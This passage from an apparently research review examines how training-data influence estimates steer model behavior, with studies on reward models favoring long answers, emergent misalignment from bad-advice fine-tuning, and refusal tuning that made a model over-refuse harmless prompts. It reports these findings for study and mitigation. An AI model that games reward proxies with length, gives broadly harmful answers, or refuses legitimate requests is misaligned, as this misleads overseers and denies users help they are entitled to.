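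The experiment was not a pure reweighting, because the researchers generated new strings instead of changing the weights of existing ones. They also needed models whose behavior on the omitted strings they already knew. The "almost equal" strings were expected to make counting more complex. They worked, but by lowering the measured complexity of both solutions, and lowering it more for nesting. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

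In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used a susceptibility to forecast which data would help a model learn faster. Their data were 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty squares. A grid "percolates" if a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate percolating grids one square at a time, using training grids that ranged from sparse to dense.

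Most squares have little effect on whether a grid percolates, so the researchers focused on critical squares, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the squares the model has already seen. The part of the susceptibility that comes from these squares suggested that sparse grids make percolation easier to learn. When the researchers retrained the model, it learned to produce tall connected clusters faster with more weight on sparse grids and more slowly with more weight on dense grids.

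The susceptibility of the whole loss would not have led to this forecast. It changed sign near the middle of the density range, and Hitchcock and colleagues think it mainly reflected how well the model had adapted to the average training grid. The loss and the size of its gradient also predicted the result less cleanly. The forecast therefore depended on knowing which squares to look at. All the retraining data stayed within the original range of densities, so the experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities can help choose training data than that they can predict behavior under a shift.

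### A reward model that favors long answers

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to reward models' preference for long answers. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In public preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models tend to amplify this into a strong preference for length. Language models trained to score well with such a reward model can learn to write long, heavily formatted answers.

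To measure this bias, RM-Bench presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The bias helps in the Easy comparisons, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and hurts in the Hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B model on 74,508 preference pairs and estimated how each pair's weight would affect the loss on the three kinds of comparison. Their target was to change the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The weight of each pair was then

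weight = 1 + α · (its entry in s)

where α sets the strength of the intervention. They used α = 250 and retrained with five random seeds.

| Test | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, reweighted data | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |
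| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The gain on Hard is large, similar to the best result the researchers found for a rival method, SteerRM. That method suppresses formatting features inside a finished model and gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model. The fall on Easy was part of the target, because a model that relies less on style should do worse when style gives away the right answer.

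The Normal comparisons are the most informative about judgment, because style gives no clue to the correct answer. The reweighting was meant to lower the loss on them, but accuracy fell slightly. Loss can fall even when accuracy does, so this doesn't prove that the sign was wrong. It does suggest that the reweighting removed a bias without making the model better at recognizing correct answers.

The result is also weaker as a forecast because the researchers used the benchmark both to design the reweighting and to evaluate it. They defined the target from its losses, compared targets and strengths by their results on it, and then reported its score as their main result. RewardBench 2 is more independent, since its prompts appear in neither the training data nor the observables, but the researchers also consulted it when they chose the target. The study shows that they could find weights that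 reduce a bias they could already measure, but not that they could have predicted the model's scores on a benchmark they had never used.

**Tracing a side effect.** In the worst side effect, the model became 44.1 points worse at preferring full answers to refusals on safe questions in the Easy comparisons. The researchers suspected that the weights penalized length too heavily, because a full answer is usually much longer than a refusal.

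The weights supported this. Pairs with no refusal had an average weight of 0.99, while pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal averaged 0.51. Among the latter, the 2,112 pairs whose chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal averaged 0.27. Length explained about 60% of the shortfall. When the researchers reset these 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6 points.

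The weights reflect more than length, though. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Weights based on length alone raised accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy and caused a much larger loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

**Transfer to other models.** The researchers also used the same weights to train three other models, without computing new responses. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore save money by computing weights on a small model and using them on a larger one from the same family. The Llama result suggests that the weights depend on the original model or how it was trained, as well as on the data.

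### Rankings of harmful examples

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. For example, a language model fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong medical advice may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is a good test case because the behavior lies outside the fine-tuning data. Researchers can rank the training examples by their estimated influence on the behavior, remove some of them, retrain the model and count the harmful answers.

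Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the observable used for the ranking. The usual observable is the loss on a particular answer, and the top-ranked examples often share only wording or topic with that answer. Concept Influence instead uses

φ(w) = v · a(x, w)

where a(x, w) is the model's internal activity on a text x, and v is a direction in that activity that researchers associate with a trait such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

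In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge, with asides about identity checks and privacy. The training-data features that ranked highest by ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Those that ranked highest by Concept Influence concerned conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an average "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence separated the two kinds of examples better than ordinary influence functions.

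They also tried shortcuts that skip the derivative. The fastest takes the dot product of v with the model's activity on each training example and runs about 20 times as fast. It did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the two were far apart, as when the data were wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Methods that used gradients did better where the shift was largest, which is some of the more encouraging evidence for derivatives.

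However, a ranking can do well on half-harmless data just by finding the harmful half. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed that shortcut by training OLMo 3 7B only on bad advice, 5,900 examples at a time. To define the observable, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions and scored them for harmfulness. They then removed a fifth of the training data in different ways and retrained 12 times for each. For bad career advice, the results were:

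| Examples removed | Share of test answers that were misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to a classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to a classifier | About 47% |

The ranking was informative throughout. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately, misalignment generally rose with influence, although not at every step. Training on the least influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points below that of a random tenth, and training on the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points above it. They computed influence from the same questions they used for testing, but computing it from only half of those questions gave similar results.

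On a mixture of good and bad advice, filtering with the classifier changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. So derivatives are most useful when all the data look equally bad but some examples are worse than others for a subtler reason. Paulo and colleagues could not identify that reason. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence.

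The rankings also depend partly on the model. Influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped in retraining, but less than the model's own scores.

### When changing the weights does little

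In other experiments, the effect of reweighting did not even have the predicted sign. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models with one to seven billion parameters, they used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage declining ("helpful") and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it ("harmful").

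Each group's weight was doubled or the group was deleted, and the model was retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order. The effects were unstable, sometimes had the wrong sign, and gave no reliable advantage over changing random examples. Tests with other weights found no consistent relation between the size of the change and its effect.

The researchers then kept the same examples but rewrote the answers. Rewriting them to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to attempt an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

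They repeated the comparison for refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's average score on five tests of how it responds to harmful requests, where a higher score means safer responses. The unmodified model averaged 80.5.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
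| Delete | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

The unmodified model may have scored well partly by luck, since even deleting random examples lowered the average by more than three points. Comparing the "helpful" and "harmful" columns with each other is therefore fairer. Doubling the weight of "helpful" examples gave a less safe model than doubling the weight of "harmful" ones, the opposite of the forecast. Deletion gave the forecast order, but by only 0.6 points. Rewriting the "helpful" examples had much larger effects than rewriting random ones, so selecting by influence score did find examples that mattered. The model became safer but also refused too many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and its score on a test of such prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

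Geertsema and Geertsema's result about residuals may explain the contrast. Changing the weight of an example that the model already fits has little effect, but changing its outcome can still have a large effect. If something similar holds for fine-tuned language models, rewriting examples should work where reweighting them fails.

The size of the change may also explain why Luo and colleagues found so little when Paulo and colleagues found a clear ranking. Removing the most influential 20% of the bad advice lowered misalignment by about five points. If the effect were proportional to the amount removed, removing 2.5% would lower it by only 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss among the chance differences between runs. Paulo and colleagues also averaged over 12 runs, which reduces those differences. But the most influential examples probably have more than a proportional effect, so the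 size of the change may not be the full explanation.

Filtering methods other than influence functions have also given poor results. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to change broad behaviors by filtering fine-tuning data, using methods that included probes of the model's activity and a language model that read each document. The filtering often did worse than removing random examples. One possible reason is redundancy. If thousands of examples teach the same habit, deleting some of them may change little, however well they are chosen.

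### Forecasts of size

The reward-model experiment implies a numerical forecast, though none of these studies set out to test one. In its theory, each loss changes by its target times α times the sampler's inverse temperature β. With 74,508 pairs, β was about 0.004, so at α = 250 the multiplier αβ was about 1. The Easy loss should therefore have risen by 2.0 and the Hard loss fallen by 2.0.

A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69, and a loss can't fall below zero. A fall of 2.0 would be possible only if the original model had been confidently wrong on many of the Hard comparisons. The weights also moved far from 1, with a standard deviation of 0.56 and 5.3% of them negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighting was far outside the linear regime. In their account, the theory gives only the direction of the reweighting, and they found empirically that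 this direction was still useful when the reweighting was this strong.

The negative weights add a further error. To handle them, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the absolute value of the weight. If the model scores the chosen answer higher by f, the swap multiplies the intended gradient by e^f. When f is 2, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as intended.

A weaker setting, with the target 4, −1, −2 and α = 100, gives a rough check of how the response grows. The forecast fall in the Hard loss was 40% as large as in the main experiment, but the average gain in accuracy, 9.2 points, was 65% as large. We would expect this if the response flattens as the weights move further, though accuracy need not change in proportion to loss.

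The researchers also tried a finer target, with a separate goal for each of five RM-Bench categories. In each, the Easy loss was supposed to rise and the Hard loss to fall by the same amount.

| Category | Relative size of the requested change | Change in Easy accuracy, points | Change in Hard accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
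| Safe questions | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

All ten changes had the requested sign, although the two for code were within one standard error of zero. The sizes of the changes did not match the targets. Code had the largest target but hardly changed, while mathematics changed the most with a target half as large. A ceiling explains part of the mismatch, since the model already handled 97% of the Hard comparisons for harmful requests correctly, but it can't explain the result for code, where the model started at 29%.

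The missing test is a numerical forecast for a dataset that wasn't used to choose the weights. The reward model would be a good place to start. A researcher could pick an unused benchmark, compute how its loss changes with the weight of each training pair, and record the forecast for several values of α before retraining. At α = 25, the weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 and would almost certainly all stay positive, so a first-order forecast would have a fair chance of being accurate.

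Small changes, however, take many training runs to measure. If the gain on Hard shrank in proportion, it would be 1.4 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is 1.2 points for models trained on the original data. Measuring the gain with a standard error of 0.3 points would take about 32 runs with each set of weights. Holding the random choices in training fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, could reduce that number.

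These studies steered or ranked behavior on unfamiliar inputs using benchmark losses, sample answers, a direction linked to the trait, or models whose behavior was already known. A stricter test would also withhold the target behavior. It would compute every response from the training data alone, forecast how much several unseen behaviors would change, and only then retrain the model and measure the changes.

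Either version should be compared with a forecast from ordinary retraining, such as a regression fitted to small models trained on different mixes. Estimating the responses for the 9B reward model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. If a forecast from a few dozen small training runs were equally accurate, a developer would have little reason to compute the derivative.
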